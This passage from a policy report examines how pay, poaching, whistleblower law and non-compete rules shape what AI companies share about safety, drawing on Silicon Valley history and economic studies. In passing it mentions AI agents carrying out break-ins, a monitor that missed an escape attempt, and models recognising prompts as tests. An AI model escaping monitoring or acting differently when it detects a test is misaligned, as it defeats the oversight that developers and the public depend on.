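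| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Workers, including contractors and former employees, who report breaches of the Act inside the company or to the authorities, and in limited circumstances to the public | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | Employees and contractors who report security flaws, illegal conduct or serious dangers from AI to the government or inside the company | Introduced in May 2025 and still a proposal in August 2026; lapses in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it |

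SB 53 goes beyond older laws by covering some dangers that break no other rule. But its threshold is high, since a catastrophic risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report internally, and give anyone who reports a monthly update on the company's response.

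Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects and weakened its safeguards. The final definition covers a safety tester but probably not a pretraining researcher like Coxon, even though he might see a danger first. Companies bid most for people who make models more capable, so many of the best-paid researchers probably have to rely on the job market for protection, and on California's general whistleblower law if they report illegal conduct.

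Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on who receives a report as well as what it says. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote after the OpenAI dismissals that existing law protects California whistleblowers who report internally or to the government or law enforcement, but not those who go to the press or private groups. He knew of no law that would protect a disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Based on what was known in early October, Nolan concludes that the three researchers likely wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers.

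Bullock has a reasonable case. If employees could give confidential designs to any group that called itself a safety organisation, companies would struggle to protect legitimate secrets, and a spy could use the same excuse. But government agencies may lack the staff to judge a technical warning quickly, while groups such as METR have people who can. A law could protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators.

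EU law will probably do little to protect an employee in San Francisco who reports to American managers. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU, but Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. The London staff may therefore have better legal protection than many Californian researchers, although their non-competes make it harder to change jobs.

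The federal bill would cover more people than SB 53, and employers couldn't make employees sign away its protections. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. For a researcher who earns $500,000 a year and has $24 million in unvested shares, the value of these remedies would depend largely on whether a court also made the company pay for the lost equity.

Legal protection can still matter to rich employees because it lowers the chance that the company fires them. In the earlier example, the researcher with no rival offer stays silent when she sees a 20 percent chance of dismissal, but she would speak if a law covered her disclosure and reduced that chance to 5 percent. The law would need penalties large enough to deter a company worth more than a trillion dollars, since Johnson and colleagues found that bans on retaliation improved workplace safety only where the penalties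 were strong.

### Why the known cases can't give a rate

Public cases can't show whether high pay makes speaking up more or less common, because employees who notice a danger and say nothing leave no record. Suppose that 20 people have spoken up about serious dangers at AI companies. They could be half of the 40 people who saw such dangers or 1 percent of 2,000, and the public cases would look the same.

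Successful internal reports are also hard to see. If a researcher tells her manager about a flaw and the manager fixes it, neither has much reason to call a journalist. The two warnings about monitoring at OpenAI probably became news because a break-in followed. Public cases therefore make internal reporting look less effective than it is.

Fame also distorts the record, because newspapers will cover a well-known researcher's resignation but may ignore a contractor who makes the same complaint. This would make employees with scarce skills appear braver than others even if both groups spoke up equally often. Most pay packages are private, so outsiders usually can't compare what a critic gave up with what silent colleagues stood to lose.

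Even the apparent increase in criticism since 2024 is uncertain. OpenAI's old exit agreements suppressed criticism and forbade people to reveal that the agreements existed, so outsiders could not tell why former employees were quiet. Some of the increase may come from people who would have objected earlier but feared losing their shares. Break-ins by AI agents have also given employees more to object to and journalists more reason to listen.

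## Two views on whether poaching spreads knowledge or makes companies secretive

A researcher who moves to a rival takes some of what she knows with her. On what could be called the spillover view, this spreads good practice through an industry faster than published papers do. On the secrecy view, companies expect to lose knowledge this way and protect themselves by telling their staff less, publishing less and suing more. Both views come mostly from the history of American computing and economic models, and the people who developed these views were interested in growth and profits rather than safety.

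### From Shockley to Fairchild

The standard story in favour of spillovers begins with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and started a company in Palo Alto, California, in 1955. He hired talented people but managed them badly. In May 1957 eight of his employees told his financial backer, Arnold Beckman, that they could no longer work under him, according to PBS's *The Traitorous Eight Traitorously Leave Shockley Semiconductor*. Beckman agreed to bring in a new manager. The journalist Don Hoefler (2012), in a newspaper history from about 1971, wrote that Shockley vetoed a plan to remove him from operating control. The eight then quit and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor founders* calls Silicon Valley's first silicon spin-out.

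Fairchild soon lost people in the same way. Its first general manager, Ewart Baldwin, left in March 1959 and took ten key employees to a new company funded by Rheem Manufacturing. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Ronald Gilson writes that scores of companies trace their origins to former Fairchild employees, most prominently Intel. Robert Noyce, who helped found both Fairchild and Intel, pointed to "the mobility of our personnel, which quickly diffuses knowledge of new techniques".

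According to Gilson, papers could not have spread this knowledge in the same way, because much of what it took to make a working chip was tacit. But Shockley's company never recovered from losing the eight, and the last of its three owners closed it in 1968.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The best-known evidence for the spillover view compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. In 1965 Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley had caught up (Gilson puts it 15 percent ahead). Saxenian (1996), in *Inside-Out*, reports that Silicon Valley added some 150,000 technology jobs between 1975 and 1990, triple the number added along Route 128.

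Saxenian's explanation is that Silicon Valley's companies learned from one another while they competed. Engineers changed jobs often (turnover at the region's electronics firms was above 35 percent a year in the 1970s) and kept in touch with former colleagues. Route 128's large companies preferred secrecy and loyalty. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the biggest of them, made almost everything itself and typically treated people who left as pariahs.

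One of her cases compares two makers of workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers. Apollo, near Boston, started first and by most accounts had the better product, but it kept its designs proprietary. Sun, in California, published its specifications, bought most of its parts from outside and sold its machines for half the price. It stayed ahead of imitators by releasing four generations of major products in its first five years. By 1989 Sun led the market and Apollo had fallen to fourth place.

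Some of this evidence doesn't support the claim that people spread knowledge faster than papers. Insiders told Saxenian that the work on chips and software at DEC's Palo Alto research laboratory did more for Sun and other local companies than for DEC. The findings spread through technical papers and industry forums, without anyone having to poach the researchers. Saxenian describes a generally open region in which job changes were one of several ways knowledge spread.

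Two regions are also a very small sample, and they specialised in different products. Route 128 depended heavily on minicomputers, which lost ground to cheaper machines in the 1980s. Some scholars think this explains more of Route 128's decline than secrecy does.

### Gilson's legal explanation

Saxenian attributed the difference in job-hopping to culture. Gilson thought this left open why the cultures differed, and he explained it by non-compete agreements, which Massachusetts courts enforced if they were reasonable and California courts did not. California's rule dates from the 1870s, so it wasn't designed to help technology companies, and it long predates Silicon Valley's culture.

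Trade-secret law was roughly the same in both states, so it can't explain the difference. It is also weak against an engineer who takes only what she remembers, because the old employer has to prove that the new employer used a secret. A non-compete avoids this problem by keeping the engineer away from competitors until her knowledge has lost its value.

Gilson argues that even if free movement benefits all companies, they may not allow it without a law, because each does best if everyone's staff can move except its own. Suppose that each company in a region gains $3 million from what newcomers bring and loses $2 million from what leavers take. Each is then $1 million better off than if nobody moved. But a company that ties down its own staff while hiring other people's gains the full $3 million, so each will try it, and if all succeed they gain nothing. California's rule prevented this.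 Early lawsuits against departing employees proved "inconclusive or protracted", as Saxenian put it (quoted in Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny*), and most firms came to accept high turnover.

Gilson did not recommend the rule for every industry, because free movement makes a company's discoveries less profitable and could discourage it from investing in them. He thought the rule was most likely to be worthwhile where each advance builds on earlier ones, as in computing, and AI seems to fit that description. But frontier AI also takes enormous investment. In the model in *Trade secret laws, labor mobility, and innovations* (Motta and Rønde, 2002), a non-compete works better when the company's own spending matters most, but not when the researcher's contribution is crucial, because without one the company has to reward her success. An AI company depends on both, so it is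 unclear from the theory whether a non-compete would work better there. Researchers have since tested Gilson's claim statistically.

### Why a company may tell its staff less

In Gilson's account, Silicon Valley companies could not stop employees from taking what they knew to competitors, and they adapted by becoming more open. Rønde (2001), in *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing*, also assumes weak legal protection but concludes that a company in this position may do best to let fewer employees know its secrets, even though this makes its work less efficient.

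An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A company earns $100 million a year from a secret training method that one researcher knows. If it tells a second researcher, it can earn $112 million a year. But if either researcher takes the method to a rival, the company loses $100 million. Each decides independently whether to leave.

| Chance that each informed researcher leaves | Expected earnings if one knows | Expected earnings if two know | Better choice |
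|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $93 million | Tell the second |
| 30% | $70 million | $61 million | Keep it from her |
| 90% | $10 million | $13 million | Tell the second |

If the chance of a leak through each researcher is 10 percent, telling the second researcher raises the total chance from 10 to 19 percent. This costs the company $9 million on average, which is less than the extra $12 million it gains. If the chance through each is 30 percent, telling the second raises the total from 30 to 51 percent, and the average cost of $21 million exceeds the gain. Telling the second researcher stops being worthwhile at about 14 percent, so a bidding war that raised the chance through each researcher from 10 to 30 percent would make the company more secretive.

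The last row is surprising because above about 86 percent the method will almost certainly leak anyway, so the company may as well get the benefit of sharing it. The same is true when many employees already know the method. If ten know it and each has a 35 percent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one leaves is almost 99 percent, and telling an eleventh adds less than half a percentage point. This may be partly why Silicon Valley's companies stopped trying to contain what their engineers knew. The two views can also both be true, since some poaching could make companies secretive and a great deal more could make them give up on secrecy.

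Rønde found that a company does better to give employees different information than to give some more than others. In the example, it could teach each researcher half of the method. Suppose this cut its earnings to $90 million. A rival would need both halves, so if each researcher had a 30 percent chance of leaving, the chance of a leak would be only 9 percent. The company could then expect $81 million, more than with either of the other choices. The arrangement protects the company less if the rival hires the two researchers together, as Meta did with part of the Scale AI team, because the chance of a leak is 30 percent again and the company can expect only $60 million.

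Splitting up knowledge like this could be bad for safety. If a danger arises from how the two halves of a method interact, a researcher who knows only one half is unlikely to see it.

Rønde also found that limiting information is most profitable when competition is neither very weak nor very tough. There are two likely reasons. A leak does little harm when competition is weak. When competition is very tough, two companies with the same secret would compete away most of the profit, so a rival won't offer much for the researcher and her employer can afford to keep her. Frontier AI is probably in between, since a few companies compete hard but each could still make very large profits.

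Secrecy has drawbacks that could limit all of this. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018) reports on interviews at HP Labs, the research arm of Hewlett-Packard, where staff complained about delay more often than about worse decisions or less creativity. Delay is a serious problem if being first matters and a lead doesn't last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure compares countries, but an AI company whose lead lasts only months has little reason to accept security rules that delay it by weeks.

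Telling a second person might even make a leak less likely. *Employee opportunism and redundancy in firms* (Feinstein and Stein, 1988) presents a theory in which an employee is less tempted to leave with a project if someone else at the company may be working on it too, because she would no longer have it to herself. If telling the second researcher cut each one's chance of leaving from 30 to 15 percent, the company could expect about $84 million and should tell her. The theory fits an engineer who wants to found a start-up around one idea better than a researcher whom a large rival is hiring for her general ability.

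### Paying for secrecy and suing over it

A company can also pay people to stay. *Knowledge protection in firms* describes unvested equity and other deferred rewards as a standard way to protect knowledge. *Trade secret protection, multinational firms and international trade* (Klein, 2023) similarly models companies that give employees terms good enough to stop them from taking secrets. An AI company that grants a lot of unvested equity may therefore be able to tell its staff more. If so, the equity that gives a researcher a reason to keep quiet about a danger could also make her more likely to learn of it.

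Zabojnik (2002), in *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms*, examines how secrets affect pay at different levels of a company. He assumes that each manager knows the secrets of his own level and every level below. In his model, managers may have a reason to overpay their subordinates and to protect secrets more than is good for the company. This makes sense if a manager's value to rivals depends partly on secrets his subordinates also know, because he is less valuable to other rivals once a subordinate has taken those secrets to a competitor. If that happens at AI companies, some of their secrecy protects research directors' careers without benefiting shareholders.

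Lawsuits are the most visible form of protection, and their results have been mixed. Fairchild sued Baldwin and Rheem, alleging that they had stolen its process manual. The parties settled for $70,000 and a promise to stop using one step of the process. A former Rheem insider told Hoefler that the court was less impressed by the complaint after hearing what Fairchild's own founders had done to Shockley. The suit still hurt Rheem's semiconductor business, which Rheem sold in 1961. When Fairchild sued another group of former employees, they picked a process they had no interest in and promised not to use it. Litigation was harsher on the East Coast, where Sperry sued the founders of National Semiconductor, in Connecticut, and by Hoefler's account crippled the company.

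A lawsuit over self-driving cars shows why open companies worry about departing employees. Google let its employees see information about almost every upcoming product. In 2017 its sister company Waymo sued Uber, alleging that a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, had taken more than 14,000 documents on self-driving cars before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. It is much easier to prove that someone copied files than that they used what they remembered, so such suits do little to stop tacit knowledge from spreading. Gilson adds that where everyone changes jobs, an employer that sues former staff may find it harder to recruit.

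### Whether safety know-how is different

All these arguments concern knowledge of how to make AI models more capable, which strengthens any rival that acquires it. Safety know-how might spread more easily because a company can benefit when its rivals avoid accidents. After a serious accident at one AI company, lawmakers might restrict all of them and customers might stop trusting any of them. But the accident might also send customers to the other companies, so this benefit isn't guaranteed. Many methods also improve both safety and capability, so sharing them can strengthen rivals, and even harmless knowledge takes staff time to write up.

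If a rival's accident would cost a company a net $2 billion, sharing knowledge that lowers the chance of that accident by one percentage point is worth $20 million to the company. The table applies this calculation to three kinds of knowledge. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the company could share | Benefit from fewer accidents at rivals | Staff time | Competitive advantage lost | Embarrassment and legal risk | Net result of sharing |
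|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test for dangerous abilities | $20 million | $3 million | $2 million | $0 | Gains $15 million |
| A training method that also improves the product | $40 million | $3 million | $300 million | $0 | Loses $263 million |
| An account of an embarrassing failure | $40 million | $1 million | $4 million | $60 million | Loses $25 million |

The test is easy to share because it doesn't improve anyone's product. The company might still withhold some questions, since a test of whether a model can help with a weapon may itself contain information that would help. Rivals have little need to poach the researcher for a test they can get free, but they might still want her judgment in interpreting the results.

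Training methods are a harder case. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, can make it both less likely to give harmful advice and more pleasant to use. No company would publish its best version of such a method just to make rivals safer. But a rival might well hire the person who developed it, and would get the safety benefit along with the better product. The spillover view is most persuasive for methods like this. Companies also have the most reason to restrict what their staff know about them, and the restrictions may keep a company's own safety testers from learning how the model was trained.

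A failure is embarrassing only to the company where it happened, so a new employer will be glad to hear about it. A researcher who has moved can warn her new colleagues that a certain kind of monitoring missed an escape attempt. Her confidentiality agreement probably forbids this, but her old employer would struggle to prove that she had broken it. She may still prefer not to mention a failure that was partly her fault. Contact between former colleagues could also spread knowledge. *The upside of losing innovative employees to competitors* (Wagner and Goossen, 2019) found that people who move act as "bridges" and lead to more collaboration between their old and new employers.

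The account of the failure is also an example of how secrecy could leave all the companies worse off. If the account were worth $40 million to each of four companies, they would gain $160 million together, more than the $65 million it costs the company that publishes it. But that company will keep it secret unless the others agree to publish theirs or a law requires it. Gilson's companies had the same difficulty with non-competes, and California's law solved it for them by accident. The training method would stay secret even if the company counted everyone's gains, because $160 million is less than the company would lose by publishing it.

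Poaching has opposing effects on how openly a company shares its research. If a rival will soon learn a method from a new hire, the company gives away less by publishing it and so has less reason to withhold it. But the risk of poaching also gives the company more reason to keep the method from most of its own staff. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger.

### What would support each view

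If the spillover view is right, safety practices should appear at a company soon after it hires people who used them elsewhere, and sooner than at companies that could only read about them. The team that lost those people should still be able to do its work. The direction of movement also matters. SignalFire found that far more people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. If Anthropic is the more careful company, as it says it is, most of those moves took people to the company that already had better practices, and the less careful company learned little.

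If the secrecy view is right, a company that loses researchers to a rival should afterwards restrict internal access more and publish less than similar companies that lost nobody. This should apply to safety work as well as to methods that make its models more capable. Showing that AI companies became more secretive as pay rose wouldn't be enough, because their models also became far more valuable over the same years. That made the models more attractive to spies and thieves, which would have been reason enough to tighten security. Outsiders can count papers and lawsuits, but they can't see who has access to what inside a company.

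Both views could be right. Frontier companies might learn a lot about safety from each other's former employees while regulators, universities and the public learn less and less. A count of published papers would then support the secrecy view, while interviews with the companies' safety testers would support the spillover view.

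## What research on non-competes and trade-secret law shows

Changes in the law are better evidence than trends at AI companies on whether poaching spreads knowledge or makes companies secretive. When a state court makes non-competes easier to enforce, employees suddenly have a harder time joining a competitor, but the ruling doesn't change the technology they work on. Economists can then compare that state with states whose law didn't change.

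The comparison is fair only if the law changed for reasons unrelated to the local economy. If a legislature weakened non-competes because its technology companies were already growing fast, the growth would look like a result of the law. The most useful studies therefore rely on accidental changes in the law and on court rulings in private disputes. These studies cover many industries over several decades, but not the companies now bidding for AI researchers.

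### How much non-competes slow people down

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used a monthly government survey of workers in the 20 largest metropolitan areas and found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than their counterparts outside California. They had no direct evidence that California's law on non-competes was the reason, and wrote that they couldn't rule out local culture. Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, points out that the three economists found no such difference in other industries, although the law applies to all of them. Perhaps the law wasn't the cause, or perhaps employers outside computing have less reason to use non-competes, even where courts would enforce them.

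Michigan provided something closer to an experiment. A 1905 statute had made non-competes void there, as in California. In March 1985 the legislature repealed it as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without noticing that it had lifted the ban. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes as a motive in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis. A Michigan lawyer who practised at the time told them the change was "really out of the blue".

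The study used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in one of ten other states that it classed as not enforcing non-competes. It counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After 1985 the rate of moves rose from 7.18 to 8.98 percent in Michigan, but it rose more in the other states, from 7.95 to 10.80 percent. If Michigan's rate had risen as much, it would have reached about 10 percent, so the new law seems to have prevented roughly one move in ten. Carlino gives the study's published estimate of the reduction as 8 percent. An earlier version of the study put it at 19.8 percent for inventors outside the car industry.

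The effect was larger for inventors who worked in a narrow technical field or whose patents built mainly on their own employer's earlier ones. Marx and colleagues give the example of a speech-recognition scientist, who can use her skills at only a few companies, most of them her employer's competitors. A general programmer can also find work in other industries, such as banking.

These results have a serious weakness. Michigan's courts refused to enforce non-competes signed before the 1985 reform, so the effect should have grown slowly as people signed new contracts. Instead, it was strong in the first years and then faded. One legal scholar's ranking also puts Connecticut and Washington, two of the ten comparison states, among the country's stricter enforcers.

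The timing has possible explanations. Law journals publicised the change, so some employees may have believed their old agreements now bound them. Another Michigan lawyer recalled that judges enforced non-competes readily at first and later "got sick of" them. Still, the estimate is less reliable than readers might assume from the huge number of inventors.

Carlino examined the same reform and found no sign that it hurt new businesses. Between 1977 and 2013, new firms appeared in Michigan at about the rate expected from the comparison states. They also created 6 to 8 percent more jobs for a doubling of enforcement, though this increase was no longer statistically significant when he compared Michigan with a weighted mix of states that matched it more closely. Patents in mechanical engineering rose, and drug patents fell. Carlino didn't measure how often people changed jobs, so his results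 don't contradict the finding that inventors moved less. But they are evidence against the idea that less movement always means less invention, at least in a state dominated by car makers.

Oregon banned non-competes for low-paid workers in 2008, and Hawaii banned them for technology workers in 2015. In a 2023 review of the research, Evan Starr, an economist who has written several of the main studies, reports that such bans raised job mobility by 11 to 17 percent and wages by 3 to 4 percent.

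In *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025) found that stricter enforcement of non-competes lowers pay and makes workers change jobs less often, and that some of the harm reaches workers in other states. They attribute the lower pay to weaker outside options. Having fewer good alternatives should also make employees more cautious about speaking up.

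### What happens to invention

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) uses scores for every state's non-compete law in each year from 1991 to 2014, so that its findings don't depend on one state. The scores reflect factors such as what a company must prove and whether a judge may rewrite an overly broad agreement. They changed 73 times, and nine in ten changes came from court decisions. In a 2002 Virginia case, for example, a judge held that letting an employee keep her job wasn't enough in return for her signing a non-compete. The ruling weakened agreements that employers had imposed on existing staff.

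After an average tightening of the law, a state's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 16 to 18 percent. The drop grew over the following ten years. The most original patents fell at least as much, so companies weren't merely filing fewer trivial ones. Technologies concentrated in states that tightened their laws also lost ground nationally, which means invention didn't simply move to other states.

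The law could have this effect in several ways, including the one relevant here, the spread of knowledge. Earlier researchers had found that knowledge tends to travel with inventors who change jobs, but, as Marx and colleagues note, they struggled to show that the moves caused the spread. For instance, two companies whose work is converging will cite each other's patents more and also hire each other's staff. A change in the law reduces the hiring without directly changing what the companies work on.

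Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found that when non-competes became easier to enforce, patents citing other American companies fell twice as much as patents that didn't. Patents also fell most in the technologies where inventors' job moves fell most. Both results fit the view that inventors carry useful knowledge to new employers.

*Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) uses a different record of legal changes. Its findings agree with those of Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei on the main points but not on new businesses.

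| After an average tightening | Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei | Reinmuth and Rockall |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 16–18% fewer, weighted by citations | 14% fewer within five years |
| Inventors changing employer | Fewer | 31% fewer after five years |
| Use of other companies' knowledge | Larger fall in patents that cite other companies | Companies cite their own patents more and others' less |
| New businesses | Fewer | Little change overall |
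| Signs of a switch from patents to secrecy | No detectable change in reported use of trade secrets | No shift between patents on products and on processes |

The effects were larger in settings that resemble AI. Reinmuth and Rockall report that patents fell by 32 percent in young fields, including many in software, and by about 13 percent in older ones. Job changes fell by 64 percent among inventors at venture-backed companies.

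Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei left California and Washington out of their main analysis because patenting in both states grew so fast during the dot-com boom that no other state offered a fair comparison. Including them made the estimated effects, if anything, larger. But comparing states still works worst for California, where most frontier AI companies are.

### Whether companies become more secretive

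If non-competes and secrecy are substitutes, a company that can't keep its staff should protect its knowledge in other ways. It might rely more on patents, since a patent still protects an invention after the inventor leaves, or share information with fewer people.

Kang and Lee (2022), whom Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei cite, found that companies in California traded off patents against secrecy after non-competes became even harder to enforce there. The companies probably shifted towards patents, because a secret is worth less when the people who know it can leave. A patent publishes the invention, so making it easier for workers to change jobs may sometimes lead companies to disclose more.

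Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei tested on a larger scale whether companies shifted towards secrecy when non-compete law became stricter. Listed companies must discuss valuable trade secrets in their annual reports. Among companies that ever mentioned such secrets, about 87 percent did so in a typical year, and stricter law raised that share by only about 1 percent. The estimate rules out a rise of more than 3 percent.

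This is weak evidence about secrecy inside companies. An annual report shows that a company has secrets, but not how many it has or how many employees know them. If a company used to tell 500 engineers about a method and now tells 20, its report would contain the same sentence. Patents and annual reports therefore can't test Rønde's prediction that companies facing poaching will share secrets with fewer employees.

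Trade-secret law can block a job change even without a non-compete. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which some states accept, a court may keep an employee out of a new job because she could hardly do it without using her old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, in 1995, an appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager who had signed a confidentiality agreement, but not a non-compete, from starting work at Quaker Oats for about five months.

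The inevitable disclosure doctrine would be powerful in AI. A researcher who has spent a year choosing the data for a training run can't forget which choices failed, and a judge might reasonably conclude that she would use what she remembers. California's courts reject this reasoning, so an AI company there has to show that someone used or threatened to use its secrets.

States sometimes changed their trade-secret rules in the same years as their non-compete rules, which could have distorted the results on patents. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei therefore controlled for which states had adopted inevitable disclosure and a uniform trade-secrets statute. Their estimates barely changed, so non-competes appear to have their own effect on patents. The check doesn't measure how either trade-secret rule affects what companies tell their staff.

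### The case for non-competes

Some legal scholars think the evidence against non-competes is much weaker than people believe. They first question the claim that California's ban on non-competes helps explain Silicon Valley's success. The ban had important exceptions during the region's rise, and companies there could restrain staff in other ways, such as lawsuits, long contracts and pay that employees forfeited by leaving. Engineers around Boston also changed jobs and founded spin-offs in the 1970s and 1980s, and the region later recovered, especially in the life sciences.

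These are good objections to an explanation based on two regions. The point about forfeited pay matters most for AI, because unvested equity discourages researchers from leaving even in a state that bans non-competes. Equity makes poaching more expensive, since a rival may have to pay a researcher for the shares she gives up, but a court order enforcing a non-compete can delay the move however much the rival offers.

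The same scholars argue that non-competes encourage companies to train people. In an invented example, a company could spend $1 million teaching a new employee to run its safety tests, and the training would make her work worth $600,000 a year more than it costs to employ her. If she stays for two years, the company gains $200,000. If there is an even chance that she will leave after one year, it can expect only $900,000 in return and won't train her. A non-compete could make the training worthwhile by discouraging her from leaving early. Shares that vest in the second year could do the same, provided no rival compensates her for giving them up.

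Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei found some support for the argument about investment. When non-competes became stricter, listed companies raised their research spending by 10.4 percent relative to their assets. But the same companies' patents fell by 26.8 percent, which suggests that the extra money didn't make up for the loss of outside knowledge. Jeffers (2023), however, studied different legal changes and found that companies invested more in buildings and equipment but not in research.

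Evidence on training is mixed too. According to Starr, some studies find more training where courts enforce non-competes, but the workers don't earn more as a result. Companies may be training more because they can't hire experienced people from competitors and have to train outsiders instead. In that case, the extra training would partly offset harm the non-competes caused.

The critics' strongest objection is about measurement. Several early studies divided states into those that enforce non-competes and those that don't, although almost all states enforce reasonable ones. Different scales for scoring the law give only moderately similar results, and most studies record what the law allows but lack data on which employees had signed a non-compete. Newer studies partly address these problems by using finer scores and many more legal changes, but the scores still depend on legal experts'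 judgments about which rules matter most.

The research provides good evidence that non-competes slow workers' movement between employers, and weaker but reasonable evidence that they slow the spread of ideas. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their conclusion to current levels of enforcement in the United States. They accept that at some level of enforcement, employers' added incentive to train people or take on long, risky projects might outweigh the harm.

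### Terms that courts would not enforce

Employers often use non-competes that no court would uphold. In one survey, 29 percent of companies based in California said that all their employees had signed one, even though such terms are void there. These agreements still do harm because many employees heed them.

A national survey by Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found that workers who had signed a non-compete were about as likely to cite it as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer in states that wouldn't enforce it as in states that might. In a second study, Prescott and Starr found that workers tended to believe their non-competes were valid, and that this belief affected their behaviour more than the law did. Employers encouraged this mistake in states that didn't enforce non-competes, where they were twice as likely to remind a worker of the terms after a competitor had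 offered her a job.

Prescott and Starr then told some of the workers what the law really was. Those with void non-competes became more open to working for a competitor, but the terms still influenced some of them, because they feared a lawsuit anyway or felt that breaking a promise would be wrong or would damage their reputation.

The findings are a poor guide to researchers with $100 million offers, since the typical American with a non-compete earned about $14 an hour in 2014. Those researchers will also have lawyers, and their new employers will probably pay the fees. The findings may apply to junior testers and contractors at the same companies, who may also overestimate what a confidentiality agreement forbids. If they believe it bars them from reporting a danger to a regulator, a law that permits such reports won't help them until they learn about it.

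### When companies agreed not to bid

California's ban on non-competes doesn't stop employers from making agreements with each other. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and several other technology companies secretly agreed not to approach one another's employees. An engineer could still apply for a job at a rival, but its recruiters wouldn't call her, so she might never learn what she could earn there.

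The US Justice Department sued six companies in 2010 over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees, and the companies settled by promising to stop. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action over lost pay. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled it for $415 million in 2015, after the judge rejected an earlier settlement as too low. That was about $6,500 per employee before legal fees, a small fraction of a year's salary for most of them.

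Companies wouldn't have taken this legal risk if they had expected bidding to make little difference. But the case is better evidence of their fear of rising pay and lost staff than of how bidding affects the flow of knowledge. Comparing the years before and after the agreements ended wouldn't settle that question, because a recession and the spread of smartphones changed the industry at the same time.

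The episode also limits what AI companies can do now. If they found that poaching was damaging their safety teams, they couldn't simply agree not to recruit each other's safety researchers, because such an agreement would restrain competition for workers even if its purpose were to keep the teams together.

### The law at the end of 2026

In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, issued a rule that would have voided almost all non-competes nationwide. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The commission can still challenge individual agreements it considers unfair.

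State law therefore continues to decide most cases. Minnesota joined California, North Dakota and Oklahoma in 2023 by banning nearly all new non-competes, while most other states enforce reasonable ones. Since July 2025, Florida has allowed employers to restrict well-paid staff for up to four years if the agreement meets certain conditions. An AI company that moved its researchers to Florida could, at least on paper, keep them from joining rivals while several generations of models were released.

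Britain has considered reforming non-competes but has not settled on a change. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed to limit them to three months, but it left office without passing the law. Its Labour successor published a paper in November 2025 asking for views on options including a time limit and a ban. Judges still apply the test of reasonableness.

### What applies to safety know-how

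Economists measure the spread of knowledge by patents and citations because these leave a public record, but much safety know-how spreads without one. If a tester moves to a rival and teaches her new colleagues to recognise when a model has identified a prompt as a likely test, nobody files a patent, and her old employer gets no citation. The effects on patents, such as a fall of 16 percent, therefore can't be used as estimates of the effects on the spread of safety methods.

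The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over. Reinmuth and Rockall explain their results partly by inventors' knowledge of failures, such as ideas a laboratory tried and abandoned. AI researchers who change employers probably take knowledge of safety failures with them in the same way.

Non-competes may also restrict safety researchers more than other engineers. The Michigan study found the largest effects among people with narrow skills. Someone who specialises in monitoring frontier models can use that skill at only a handful of companies, and a non-compete could name all of them. Unlike the speech-recognition scientist, though, she could move to a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, which an ordinary non-compete might not cover because neither sells AI models. Restricting moves between companies could therefore lead some safety researchers to take their know-how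 to outside evaluators, where the public might benefit more from it.

Non-competes could also push people out of the field. Starr describes evidence that inventors were 67 percent more likely to change industry after non-competes became stricter, and that those who moved for this reason were 30 percent less productive. A safety researcher who works at a hedge fund while waiting out a one-year non-compete may not return to the field.

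A larger difficulty is that the legal changes in these studies mostly involved states where employers could already restrict movement to some degree. Evidence that slightly more freedom helps in Virginia doesn't show that a bidding war helps in San Francisco, where pay has changed much more than the law. People who move because a restriction was lifted may also differ from people who move for a $100 million offer. The second group may bring just as much knowledge, but their old employer has more reason to fear losing others.

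British reform could provide a more relevant test because it would involve the AI industry and safety know-how. If a piece of that know-how stays useful for 18 months, a researcher who waits 12 months before joining a rival can use it there for six months. Cutting the wait to three months would raise that to 15. If Britain shortened non-competes, DeepMind's methods for testing and monitoring models should therefore appear at other companies sooner. Researchers could also check whether DeepMind started to publish less or to restrict what its own staff could see, compared with companies in California, where the law had not changed. The result would be far from conclusive, because the reform would affect only one frontier company.

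## What AI companies share and what they withhold

Most research on job mobility covers inventors in every industry, but one study examines whether companies that hire AI workers become more productive.

### What AI workers bring to a new employer

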